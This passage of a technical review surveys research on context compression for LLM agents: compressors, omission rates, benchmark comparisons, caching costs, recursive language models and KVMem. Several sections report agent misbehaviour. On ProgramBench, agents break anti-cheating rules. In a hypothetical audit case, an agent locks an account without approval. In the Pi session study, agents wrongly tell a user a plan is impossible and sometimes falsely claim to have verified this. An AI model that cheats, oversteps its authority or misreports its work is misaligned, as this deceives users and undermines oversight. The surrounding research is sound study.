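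Liu and colleagues train a separate compressor, called Coca-Cola, to preserve whatever affects the agent's next action. A small language model reads the task, the agent's current reasoning and the tool output, and produces a fixed number of vectors. During training, the agent's model predicts its next action once from the full output and once from the vectors. The training adjusts the compressor to make the two predictions as similar as possible:

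loss = a × KL(p_full ‖ p_vectors) + b × CE(y, p_vectors)

The first term measures how much the prediction from the vectors differs from the prediction from the full text. The second is high when the prediction from the vectors assigns a low probability to y, the action the agent took. The constants a and b set the weight of each term.

On four sets of questions that required web searches, this compression reduced the agent's token use by 70 to 89% and its running time by 24 to 56%, and improved its answers. In one example, the agent had to find a racing driver's year of birth. After searching for information about a race, it needed only the driver's name from the results for its next search.

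The audit log is a harder case. As with SWE-Pruner Pro, training based on the agent's next action does little to make the compressor keep the permission record. Answers to web questions are mostly names and short facts that the agent can look up again, whereas an investigation needs exact identifiers, which Liu and colleagues do not keep as text. A person also can't read the vectors to check what is missing, as they could with a written summary. Like SWE-Pruner Pro, both methods need access to the model's internal numbers, which closed models don't provide.

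### Omissions in medical summaries

Medicine has some of the best measurements of what summaries leave out, because clinicians can compare a summary with the patient's record. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of a system that writes clinical notes. They found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

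An omission rate of 3.45% is much lower than the losses in the agent tests, but it can still affect most notes. If the rate is the chance that any one relevant statement is omitted, and omissions are independent, 83% of notes that should cover 50 such statements would lack at least one. The harm depends on which statement is missing. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. Both models could leave out clinically relevant information, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

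Omissions also seem to outnumber hallucinations in everyday use. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* covers 147 written comments from 10 physicians on summaries by a tool built into their record system. Most of the feedback was positive, but when physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. In one hallucination, the summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record called it "moderate". The comments can't give an omission rate, because physicians can only report missing information if they already know about it or check the record.

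Human summaries leave things out as well. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI-written and clinician-written summaries of simulated primary care records. The AI summary had the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it did not omit important information. In one of these cases, the clinician's summary had a significant omission. A fair test of an AI summary therefore compares it with both the full record and what a busy professional would have written.

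The medical figures are a poor basis for predicting losses in legal files or system logs. The writer of a clinical note knows in advance that symptoms, medication and diagnoses matter, but a contract clause or a permission change may look routine until another document shows why it is important. The audit log is also thousands of times longer than the report an investigator would want to read, so a model summarising it has to leave out far more than one writing up a single consultation.

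## Does the lost information change the outcome?

A detail missing from a summary does no harm if the agent never needs it or can look it up again. In the audit case, an agent whose summary omits the session number can search the log for it. Many studies therefore compare how many tasks an agent completes with and without compression. On programming tasks the difference is often small, though it depends on the method and the model. Counting completed tasks also fails to detect some kinds of harm.

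### Five ways of shortening, on the same repairs

Satish and colleagues ran the largest comparison, testing 65 compression policies in nearly 35,000 runs. Each policy sets how to shorten the history, when to do it and how much to remove. Three open models attempted 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 40 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, three times each. The task instruction always stayed in the prompt word for word.

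One of the methods, tool-result clearing, replaced old tool outputs with placeholders. The threshold version starts when the history passes a set length and normally keeps the three latest outputs. The history still contains the agent's own commands, such as one that opened a certain file at its third step, so the agent can identify what to reopen. The table shows the percentage of repair runs that succeeded.

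| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Devstral-24B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 53.0 | 55.7 | 41.0 |
| Truncation | 44.3 | 55.7 | 38.3 |
| Clearing old tool outputs at a threshold | 53.7 | 53.0 | 38.7 |
| Clearing old tool outputs after every step | 51.3 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| Summary of the whole history | 42.0 | 52.7 | 28.3 |
| Clearing first, then a summary | 52.0 | 54.3 | 36.3 |

With Qwen, clearing at a threshold succeeded in two more runs out of 300 than keeping the full history, which is no real difference. Summarising the whole history succeeded in 33 fewer. Much of that loss seems to come from rewriting the latest steps along with the old ones. With a fixed-heading summary, keeping the recent steps word for word raised success by 7 to 9 points in all three models.

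The ranking of the methods changed with the model. Clearing after every step worked well for Qwen and GLM but lowered Devstral's score by 17 points, and Devstral's runs often hit the step limit.

On Terminal-Bench, 11 of the 12 policies lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Satish and colleagues suspect that an agent repairing software can work out its progress from the code, while command-line work depends more on earlier outputs. But compression was also much more frequent on Terminal-Bench. For Qwen, it began at 3,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 on the repair tasks, and truncation happened about nine times per run, compared with fewer than two on the repair tasks.

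Both thresholds are far below those of most products. Google's Gemini CLI compresses at half its window by default, and Claude Code compresses close to the limit. In a smaller test on 25 repairs, raising Qwen's threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens reduced compressions from 4.85 to 1.15 per run and raised success with full summaries from 50.7% to 62.7%. The losses in the main comparison are therefore probably larger than they would be in a product with a big window.

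### Equal totals, different tasks

Two policies can solve about the same number of tasks without solving the same ones. Satish and colleagues counted a repair as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. Qwen solved 53 of the 100 repairs with its full history and 52 with clearing followed by a summary. Under the second policy, it lost eight repairs that it had solved with the full history and gained seven others.

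Compression can help with some tasks by removing distracting text and harm others by removing evidence. But some of the changes in which repairs are solved are due to chance. If a repair counts as solved when at least two of three runs succeed, one that succeeds 60% of the time will be counted as solved in about 65% of sets of three runs. Two sets run under identical conditions would therefore give different results for that repair 46% of the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the results of truncation, which lost 14 repairs and gained only three.

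For a company, the lost tasks may matter more than the total. A new compression setting could make an agent fail at a kind of investigation it has handled reliably for months, while the average score stays the same.

### Clearing or summarising?

A summary needs an extra model call, so it should perform better than deleting old outputs. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Complexity Trap* on all 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Tool outputs made up about 84% of an average turn in their preliminary tests. One version of the agent kept only the ten latest outputs and replaced the rest with placeholders. Another summarised 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten turns unchanged.

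| Model | Solved: full history | Solved: clearing | Solved: summary | Cost per task: full / clearing / summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 / $0.55 / $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 / $0.46 / $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 / $0.61 / $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 / $0.18 / $0.24 |
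| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 / $0.24 / $0.25 |

Summaries had no consistent advantage. The study concludes that neither method significantly reduces the solve rate, but in its own results, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning lost 4 points with clearing and 9 with summaries, and both losses were statistically significant.

The right settings also differ between agent programs. In OpenHands, another programming agent, keeping the latest ten outputs worked badly. Clearing older outputs did as well as summarising them only when Lindenbauer and colleagues raised the number kept to 58. They suggest this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in its history, and these take up places among the latest outputs.

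Clearing works well for software repairs because the cleared text is usually a file or a test result that the agent can get again. Clearing also never shortens the instructions. An agent that reads changing web pages, or calls a service that charges for each query, would lose more from clearing than a software repair agent does.

### Why fewer tokens can cost more

Model providers store their processing of a prompt and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. This is called prefix caching. If software changes something early in the prompt, the match ends there, and the provider charges full price for everything after the change.

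Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when a removal pays for itself. Suppose the software removes B tokens, S tokens follow them in the prompt, the agent will make R more calls, and a cached token costs a fraction c of a fresh one. The removal saves money if

R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

Suppose the audit agent clears a 10,000-token log followed by 50,000 tokens of later work, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Each later call saves the price of 1,000 uncached tokens, but reprocessing the later work adds the price of 45,000, so the agent needs 45 more calls to break even. If cached tokens cost 2.5% of the normal price, the lowest rate in the price lists that Yang and colleagues cite, it would need 195.

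The setting recommended in *The Complexity Trap* changes the prompt at every step once there are more than ten outputs. In tests without a cache discount, it made runs 19% cheaper with one Qwen model and 25% cheaper with another. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, the same runs cost 116% and 87% more, so a company that adopts the setting to halve its bill could end up paying about twice as much. The share of solved repairs hardly changed (−0.5 and +2.0 percentage points).

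Clearing many outputs at once, and only when the rule predicted a saving, removed nearly all of the extra cost. But at that price, it didn't make these two models cheaper to run than leaving the history alone. If the agent's actions had stayed the same, this clearing would have saved money with one of them, so the remaining extra cost came from the agent taking more steps when information was missing.

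Extra steps also explain why runs can take longer. On Terminal-Bench, some of Qwen's policies used about a third of the tokens but took 20 to 80% more time. When a policy included summaries, writing them took 28 to 46% of the time in successful runs. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with clearing and 50 with the full history. They suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent give up.

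### When the task is to analyse data

Most of this evidence concerns programming, but the audit agent has to answer a question from data. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that involve files, databases, documents and web pages. Compaction is unusually frequent in this study, because the model rewrites its working memory after every step. That memory holds the goal, the completed steps, the computed values with their evidence, and any open points.

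This kept prompts at about three times their initial length, while the full history grew to fourteen times. But each task cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because every rewrite was an additional call. Total input rose by 4 to 17%, and output, which costs more per token, rose to between 2.3 and 3.5 times its former level.

Average accuracy changed by at most two points in any group of models. The three strongest models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) lost 2.0 points on average. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which often answered without looking at the data, gained 0.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, which often gave up, lost 1.2. Larger effects partly cancelled out within these averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash lost 8 points on short tasks, where there was little to compress but each rewrite could still drop information. Across all models, accuracy fell by 3.3 points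 on runs whose full prompts exceeded 60,000 tokens per call.

Agents also repeated themselves more. GPT-5.5 had the answer to a question about stock exchanges by its ninth call, then spent about 300 more actions verifying it. On one of the five benchmarks, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more model calls with compaction, and none did without it. Repetition did not always mean that information was missing. In 81% of their repeated actions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were re-checking a value that was still in memory. For Gemini and GLM the figure was 14%, and Sourati and colleagues attribute the rest of their repeats to fetching what a rewrite had dropped.

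A company would notice such losses on its bill before it noticed them in the answers. In the audit case, an agent that forgot the login of 12 November could find it again by repeating the search, which would add to the bill, as long as it remembered that there had been a login.

### Learning from failed tasks

If compression makes an agent fail, the failure can show what the summary should have kept. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such failures to improve the instructions given to the summarising model. The researchers run an agent on training tasks with and without compression, and select the tasks it completes only without compression. A language model compares the two histories of each task and describes what was lost. A model then rewrites the compression instructions to cover these losses, and the researchers keep the version that works best on the selected tasks.

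In an optional second round, the model identifies which information the agent used in tasks that succeeded with compression, so that the instructions can call for shorter summaries. Neither round changes any model's weights, so the method also works with closed models.

On 168 tasks in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, GPT-4.1 succeeded 56.0% of the time with its full history and 43.5% with a general instruction to summarise. The first round of improvements raised this to 51.2% and the second to 56.5%, while the longest prompt was about a quarter shorter than with the full history. The agent still needed about 23 steps per task, compared with 16 with the full history. The overall success rates were again nearly equal, but on the 63 hardest tasks the agent succeeded 30.2% of the time with the improved summaries and 39.7% with the full history.

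The second round lowered some scores. Accuracy on office tasks fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, and the share of exact answers on a set of search questions fell from 37.3% to 33.5%. Kang and colleagues recommend stopping after the first round when precise facts matter. Comparing failed runs with successful ones added little, since instructions based on the failed runs alone reached 50.6% on AppWorld.

The improvement from 43.5% to 56.5% shows that much of the damage came from the instructions and developers can repair it cheaply. One round cost less than $2 per benchmark, plus about $20 for the training runs on AppWorld. But the method can only learn from losses that make a task fail. If a summary drops a rule about how to do the work and the agent still completes the task, the comparison doesn't include that task.

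### Stable scores and missing rules

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured both task scores and whether rules survived compaction. They used one agent program, OpenCode, and triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The tasks take hours. In PaperBench an agent reproduces a research paper, in ProgramBench it rebuilds a program from scratch, and in PostTrainBench it trains a small language model.

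Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored nearly the same at every compaction threshold. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on PaperBench when it compacted early. It scored 0.38 with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 and above.

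No other method was better than having the model summarise its own work, not even one that also saved the full history to a file. Some were worse for certain models. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the change for Opus 4.6 was within the margin of error.

ProgramBench's instructions include three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. Each summary replaced the whole history, including these instructions, so a rule survived only if the model wrote it down again. The summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted 0.92 rules on average and the tenth omitted 1.93. Across all summaries, Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for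 GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus 4.6 also summarises its history less often, so it contributes fewer late summaries, which may explain part of the rise.

A language model judged whether each rule was present. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model counted a rule as kept and the researcher did not, so the true losses may be slightly higher than measured.

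The researchers also examined 44 real programming sessions from the SWE-chat collection, in which they identified 269 user requirements that still applied when the history was compacted. The next summary lost 19% of them overall, but it lost only 6.2% of the feature requests, compared with 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the exclusions, such as "don't touch X". A second judge, from another developer, put the overall loss at 24.5% and found the same gap between feature requests and the other two types.

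### Do agents break the rules they lose?

A missing rule changes the outcome only if the agent then breaks it. Salle and colleagues checked for this in both ProgramBench and SWE-chat. For ProgramBench, they excluded runs that had already broken a rule before the first compaction, then counted violations between consecutive summaries. For SWE-chat, they counted only requirements that became relevant again.

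| Setting | Broken after the summary dropped the rule | Broken after the summary kept it |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |
| SWE-chat | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |

Violations were more common after a rule disappeared in both comparisons, but either difference could easily be chance. Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs on two ProgramBench tasks, and in 10 of those runs it did so before any compaction, so lost rules can't explain most of its cheating. Half of the dropped requirements in SWE-chat never became relevant again.

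The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, who also created ConPact, is stronger evidence that lost instructions matter, because a reminder alone more than halved the number of sessions with deleted emails. But the experiment used a weaker model and an instruction the agent was likely to need at its next step.

### Work saved on disk

Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to agents having most of what they need in their files. After a compaction, an agent can reread its code, notes and test results. But if a rule appeared only in the conversation and a summary omits it, later summaries can't restore it.

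Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped each one a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of 12 models shorten the history to a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, with only as many steps as the original run had left. On average it completed 56.7% of the tasks, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5.

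For software repairs, the agent also had to continue with no history or summary, once with the files as it had left them and once with the original files. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Point of interruption | Web search, with summary | Repairs, with summary | Repairs, saved files only | Repairs, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
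| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

When a repair was interrupted late, the saved files alone were enough for 71.9% of the tasks. When it was interrupted a quarter of the way through, having a summary as well as the files did not help. In web search, the findings exist only in the context, and more tasks failed when the interruption came later. These results fit the explanation that losing context does less harm when the work is also saved elsewhere.

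However, the average of 56.7% is a poor estimate of everyday losses. The histories were short (8,800 tokens for an average repair), so cutting one to a tenth leaves only a few hundred tokens, a much deeper cut than the median compaction in GitHub Copilot. An agent also counted as failing if it needed one more step than the original run, even if it would have finished correctly.

An agent that can look something up again won't necessarily do so. AppWorld keeps its data in the simulated apps, so an agent can query it at any time. Yet *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that success on AppWorld fell as the context space shrank, especially on longer tasks. The gap between tasks solved in at least one of two runs and tasks solved in both also widened. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found the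 same pattern with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3. Most compressions did little harm, but a few caused the severe failures. A company that tries a task only once after switching on compression could easily miss the problem.

### Harmless compaction or forgiving benchmarks?

These results may mean that compaction is nearly harmless for capable models. That would explain why Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept their PaperBench scores under settings that lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's, although all three had the same tasks and access to files. Better models may write better summaries or resume the work more easily. This would also explain why the small open models in Satish and colleagues' study lost so much more from some methods than the leading models lost in the data-analysis study.

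The other reading is that the benchmarks miss the harm because each task has one fixed goal, the agent can save its work, and scoring is mostly based on the result alone. This explains how GPT-5.4 could keep its score while its summaries dropped more than half of the rules, and why the same compactors did so much better on late-stage repairs than on late-stage searches. Salle and colleagues also cite an experiment from the Recursive Language Models paper, in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a set of search questions but 0.1 on a task that depends on almost every line of the input.

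The second reading explains more of the evidence, but it can't explain why models differ on the same benchmark. It also doesn't prove much harm by itself, because there is too little data on broken rules. The two readings are compatible if the task determines how much information is still available and the model's ability determines how well it recovers that information. The first reading has been tested mainly on tasks where much of the information is still available.

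Salle and colleagues used a small sample of three papers from PaperBench, two programs from ProgramBench and six training tasks, with two runs for each setting. The results on PostTrainBench varied too much to show anything about the threshold. Scores cover only runs that produced a valid submission, so they leave out any failures that compaction may have caused, although no method had a consistently higher failure rate. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely compacted.

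The audit investigation combines both situations. The log stays on disk, so a capable agent that loses the permission record of 3 November from its context can find it again, as long as the context still shows that the question is open. The company's instruction not to lock any account without approval may exist only in the conversation. If a summary drops that instruction and the agent locks the billing account, the agent would still get full marks on a test that checks only whether the final report explains the change of bank details.

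## Can the raw data stay within reach?

Software can save all 7.2 million tokens of the audit log to a file and give the model a short description and the file's name. The model can then search or reopen the original. This approach, called recoverable compression, shortens the prompt as much as a summary does, but details left out of the prompt can still be retrieved if the model looks for them or software fetches them.

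### Files and references

The description of the audit log could take about 100 tokens:

```
Saved as: audit_2026-11.json (60,000 records, 1-30 November)
Fields: time, actor, action, target, session, ip, role ... (24 in all)
Actions: page.view 31,204; payment.create 18,950; ...
         permission.grant 412; payee.update 37
```

Other tools can work from the file name too. The agent can run a script that copies the 40 related records from the file into a new one, then pass the new file's name to a tool that draws a timeline. The records never pass through the model, so it can't miscopy the session number 9f3c-71ab.

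Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave programming agents the same input either in the prompt or as a file. For inputs of several million tokens, only the file worked. Oolong's 131,000-token inputs give a more informative comparison because they fit in the models' windows. On these, using a file raised OpenCode's score with GPT-5 from 32 to 52 and Claude Code's with Claude Opus 4.1 from 40 to 48, but lowered OpenCode's with Qwen3-Coder from 36 to 24. A file therefore isn't always better when the input fits in the window.

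### Summaries that link to their sources

A summary can also serve as an index to the original. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *TreeReader*, a reading program for scientific papers that follows each paper's own sections. GPT-4o writes key points for every paragraph, then summarises each section from the summaries of its parts. Readers see the summaries first and can open any section to reach the original text. They can also point at the end of a key point to see the passage it came from.

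These links make false statements easy to check. They don't reveal omissions, but every paragraph has a place in the tree, so a reader who suspects something is missing knows where to look. TreeReader's evaluation reports better skimming and searching than with an ordinary PDF reader, but it had only five participants, all computer science researchers.

In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) apply a similar idea to an agent's history. Their software summarises older messages in layers and keeps a pointer to every original message. Running on Claude Opus 4.6, their agent Volt scored higher than Claude Code on Oolong at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens. Volt can also run a model over many items in parallel, so the result doesn't show how much the pointers contributed. The comparison also isn't independent, because Ehrlich and Blackman work for the company behind Volt.

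### Dividing the reading among agents

A main agent can send out sub-agents, each of which reads one part of the data in its own context window and returns a short report. This resembles staged summarising, but once the main agent has more information, it can send a sub-agent to the same data with a new question, such as who gave svc-billing-04 its permission.

In many systems that use sub-agents, the main agent has to write out each assignment itself. *Recursive Language Models*, by Zhang and colleagues, points out that this limits the main agent to a few sub-agents, because a model can write only a limited amount of text. In their system, a program calls the sub-agents instead.

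### How a Recursive Language Model works

A Recursive Language Model (RLM) is an ordinary language model inside a programming environment. It works as follows:

1. The software starts a Python session and stores the whole input in a variable.
2. The main model receives a few facts about the input, such as its length and opening characters, but not the full text.
3. The model writes code to inspect the variable, for example by printing some lines or searching for a name.
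4. The software runs the code and shows the model only a shortened version of whatever the code prints, so a careless command can't fill the window.
5. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the input, inside a loop if necessary, and store the replies in other variables.
6. The model repeats these steps until it has an answer, which it can return from a variable. The answer can therefore be longer than anything the model could write in one reply.

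For the audit log, the model might write this loop:

```python
findings = []
for i in range(0, len(records), 800):
    part = records[i:i+800]
    findings.append(llm_query(
        "List every permission that lets an account "
        "edit payment details:\n" + str(part)))
```

This loop makes 75 calls of about 96,000 tokens each. The model chooses the question and the size of the pieces, and after looking at the findings it can write another loop with a different question.

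Zhang and colleagues call the number of levels the recursion depth. At depth 0, the model can only use code. At depth 1, its code can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths it can call further RLMs. In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the calls.

In one test, GPT-5 had 1,000 documents totalling 8.3 million tokens and had to identify the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. It searched for words such as "festival" and found a promising passage. It had another model read the document, then checked the answer with two more calls. The run cost $0.079.

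### Compaction's scores of 70.5 and 0.1

The table gives scores for GPT-5, with the average cost per question where Zhang and colleagues report one.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | Oolong (131,000 tokens) | Oolong-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the prompt | does not fit | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction agent | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
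| OpenCode, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

BrowseComp-Plus suits summaries fairly well because each answer depends on a few of the 1,000 documents, so a summariser can drop nearly everything else. Even so, searching the original text worked much better than summarising it, and OpenCode with a file did slightly better than any RLM.

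Oolong-Pairs is a list of trivia questions, each with a date and a user number. The model has to sort the questions by meaning into six categories, such as places, people and numbers, and then list every pair of users who meet a condition, such as both having asked at least one question about a number or a place. One run returned 10,731 pairs, the number of ways to pair up 147 users. If a summary failed to record that just one of those users had asked a qualifying question, the answer would lose 146 pairs. A general summary, such as "most questions concern places and people", would be useless. A table of users and their categories would be enough, but the summariser would have to know the task to produce it.

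The two compaction scores that Salle and colleagues contrast are correct, but the 0.1 doesn't show that compaction lost anything, because GPT-5 scored the same with the whole input in its prompt. A 32,000-token input also fills only about an eighth of GPT-5's 272,000-token window, so the compaction agent probably never had to compact. The failure shows that GPT-5 could not do this task by reading the text and writing out the pairs. An RLM can have sub-calls label the questions in batches and let code form the pairs.

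The typical RLM run cost no more than the alternatives, but a few runs became very long. At depth 2, the average cost on Oolong was $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25. In one run on Oolong-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder built a list of pairs in a variable, repeated the work five times, and then returned a different answer, which was wrong.

### Replications and criticism in 2026

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) repeated three of the tests and concluded that recursion is not the main source of the gains. With GPT-5, RLMs without sub-calls did better on BrowseComp-Plus (89.7 against 86.0) and on questions about program code (65.2 against 59.5), but worse on Oolong (50.5 against 53.0). With Qwen3-Coder, sub-calls helped on all three. Two of the tests have only 50 questions each, so a gap of six points is three answers. The researchers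 also left out Oolong-Pairs, where the original study found the largest benefit from sub-calls. They also criticise RLMs for often doing worse than the plain model when the input fits in the window.

A smaller replication points the same way. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran 20 questions per condition, once each, on short inputs. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on Oolong by reading directly and 60.0 as an RLM. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 as an RLM, but the zero came from wrongly formatted answers. On a simple needle test, DeepSeek fell from 100% to 85%, and its average time rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. At depth 2, when asked for "magic numbers" hidden in the input, it once ignored the text and gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

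The software is also immature. When *π²*, a study of training for long inputs, used the public RLM package, more than half of the results were incomplete because the package overflowed its own context. *Context Language Models* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested the small model Qwen3.6-27B with a 32,000-token window. On BrowseComp-Plus, summarising in the style of OpenAI's Codex beat the other existing methods, including RLMs. Small models may not write good enough code to benefit from RLMs, as Zhang and colleagues also found with an 8-billion-parameter model.

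*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) criticises both approaches. Programming agents given a file tend to search for fixed patterns when they should read each entry, while an RLM's sub-calls can read but have no tools. The paper proposes having code start a full agent, with its own tools and files, for each entry. In the audit case, such an agent could judge whether a login looked suspicious and check whether the account had used that internet address before.

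Keeping a long input outside the context window and reading it with code has worked well with strong models. Sub-calls to a model are worth making mainly when the answer requires reading nearly every line.

### KVMem: keeping what the model has already processed

An agent that reopens a file has to process the text again. KVMem, developed by Chai and colleagues, avoids this by storing the model's internal representation of the text. For every token, the attention layers compute a key, which is used to score the token's relevance, and a value, which contains what the token contributes. Ordinary software discards both when the text leaves the window, but KVMem moves them to main memory or disk in blocks of 32 tokens and keeps each block's average key as an index.

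At each step of the agent's work, the software compares the current input with these averages. For one token of the input, with a query vector q, block b receives the score

q · k̄_b / √d

where k̄_b is the block's average key and d is the length of the vectors. Softmax turns these scores into weights, as in ordinary attention. The software combines the weights over the whole input, then loads the highest-scoring blocks in their original order and adjusts their positions. The agent doesn't have to ask for anything.

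The table gives scores for Qwen3.6-27B. All the methods except full history had the same limited window, between 32,000 and 100,000 tokens depending on the test.

| Test | Full history | Compaction | Compaction and text search | KVMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S (about 115,000 tokens) | 86.6 | 45.6 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| AgentLongBench (up to 256,000) | 59.5 | 15.8 | 47.5 | 60.9 |
| AgentLongBench (512,000) | – | 22.5 | 54.0 | 53.0 |
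| AgentLongBench (1 million) | – | 32.0 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| MemoryAgentBench (over 256,000) | – | 27.5 | 34.8 | 41.0 |

Access to the original data mattered most. Adding an ordinary text search to compaction recovered much of the loss, and the combination matched KVMem on two of the five tests. KVMem's clearest advantage is speed. It took 0.4 to 1.8 seconds to prepare an answer, while compaction with text search took 11 to 39 seconds, not counting the time to write the summary.

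The gain was smaller in complete programming tasks. On 16 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, with four attempts each, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 31 of 64 runs with KVMem and 28 with compaction, a difference that could be due to chance. Average time per task fell from 52.5 to 45.8 minutes.

KVMem took up 324 gigabytes on disk for a history of 10 million tokens, whereas the text itself would need about 40 megabytes. The audit log would fit, but the researchers' server would need roughly an hour to process it the first time. The search can also miss a relevant block. A typical audit record spans about four blocks, so KVMem could load the part with the internet address and leave out the session number. As with soft tokens, outside developers can't add the method to closed models.

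### Does the agent know that something is missing?

KVMem searches the stored history at every step, whether or not the agent suspects a gap. The software in Colaco and Lahjouji's experiment, where recall stayed near 0.95, also fetched text for every question. When the data is in files or behind links, the agent usually has to decide to look. If its summary mentions only "several hundred routine permission changes", it has no obvious reason to open those records. This may be why saving the full history to a file did no better than ordinary summaries in Salle and colleagues' comparison.

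Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied this problem in a single programming session. A user of the agent program Pi wanted to copy text with the mouse without picking up stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, decided in its reasoning to intercept Pi's own copy function. The software compacted the agent's history before the agent had written any of the code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original plan was impossible.

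The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction and counted how often the agent kept to its plan. They compared Pi's standard summary with two methods that shorten the history by fixed rules and let the agent look up the original. The first, pi-vcc, leaves a brief digest. The second, designed by Woolford and called TC in the paper, keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible comments word for word. It also gives the agent a list of the kinds of content that are missing, instructions for recovering them, and a warning that earlier statements may need checking.

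| Method | Lookup tool | Kept to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | not needed | 15 of 15 |
| TC | yes | 24 of 35 |
| TC without the explanation | yes | 20 of 35 |
| TC without access to earlier reasoning | yes | 40 of 70 |
| pi-vcc | yes | 12 of 35 |
| Pi's standard summary | no | 13 of 35 |

A lookup tool alone did not help, since agents with pi-vcc kept to the plan no more often than agents with only a summary. One of them recovered its old searches but not its conclusions from them, then wrote "Now I have the complete context" and built something other than what was planned. Most of TC's advantage seems to come from keeping the agent's own words, which pointed towards the plan even though the decision itself was missing.

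Removing TC's explanation lowered the number of successes only from 24 to 20, which could be chance, but it changed what agents looked for. Agents made 37 lookups with the explanation and 37 without it. With it, 8 lookups concerned earlier designs or decisions. Six of these recovered the plan, and five of the six agents then followed it. Without the explanation, none of the lookups was about the design.

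A confident summary can also discourage agents from checking the raw data. Of the 35 standard summaries, 26 stated that intercepting the copy function was impossible, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents later said they had confirmed this themselves. On a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, none of 20 agents with the standard summary kept to the plan, compared with 14 of 20 with TC, even without access to the earlier reasoning.

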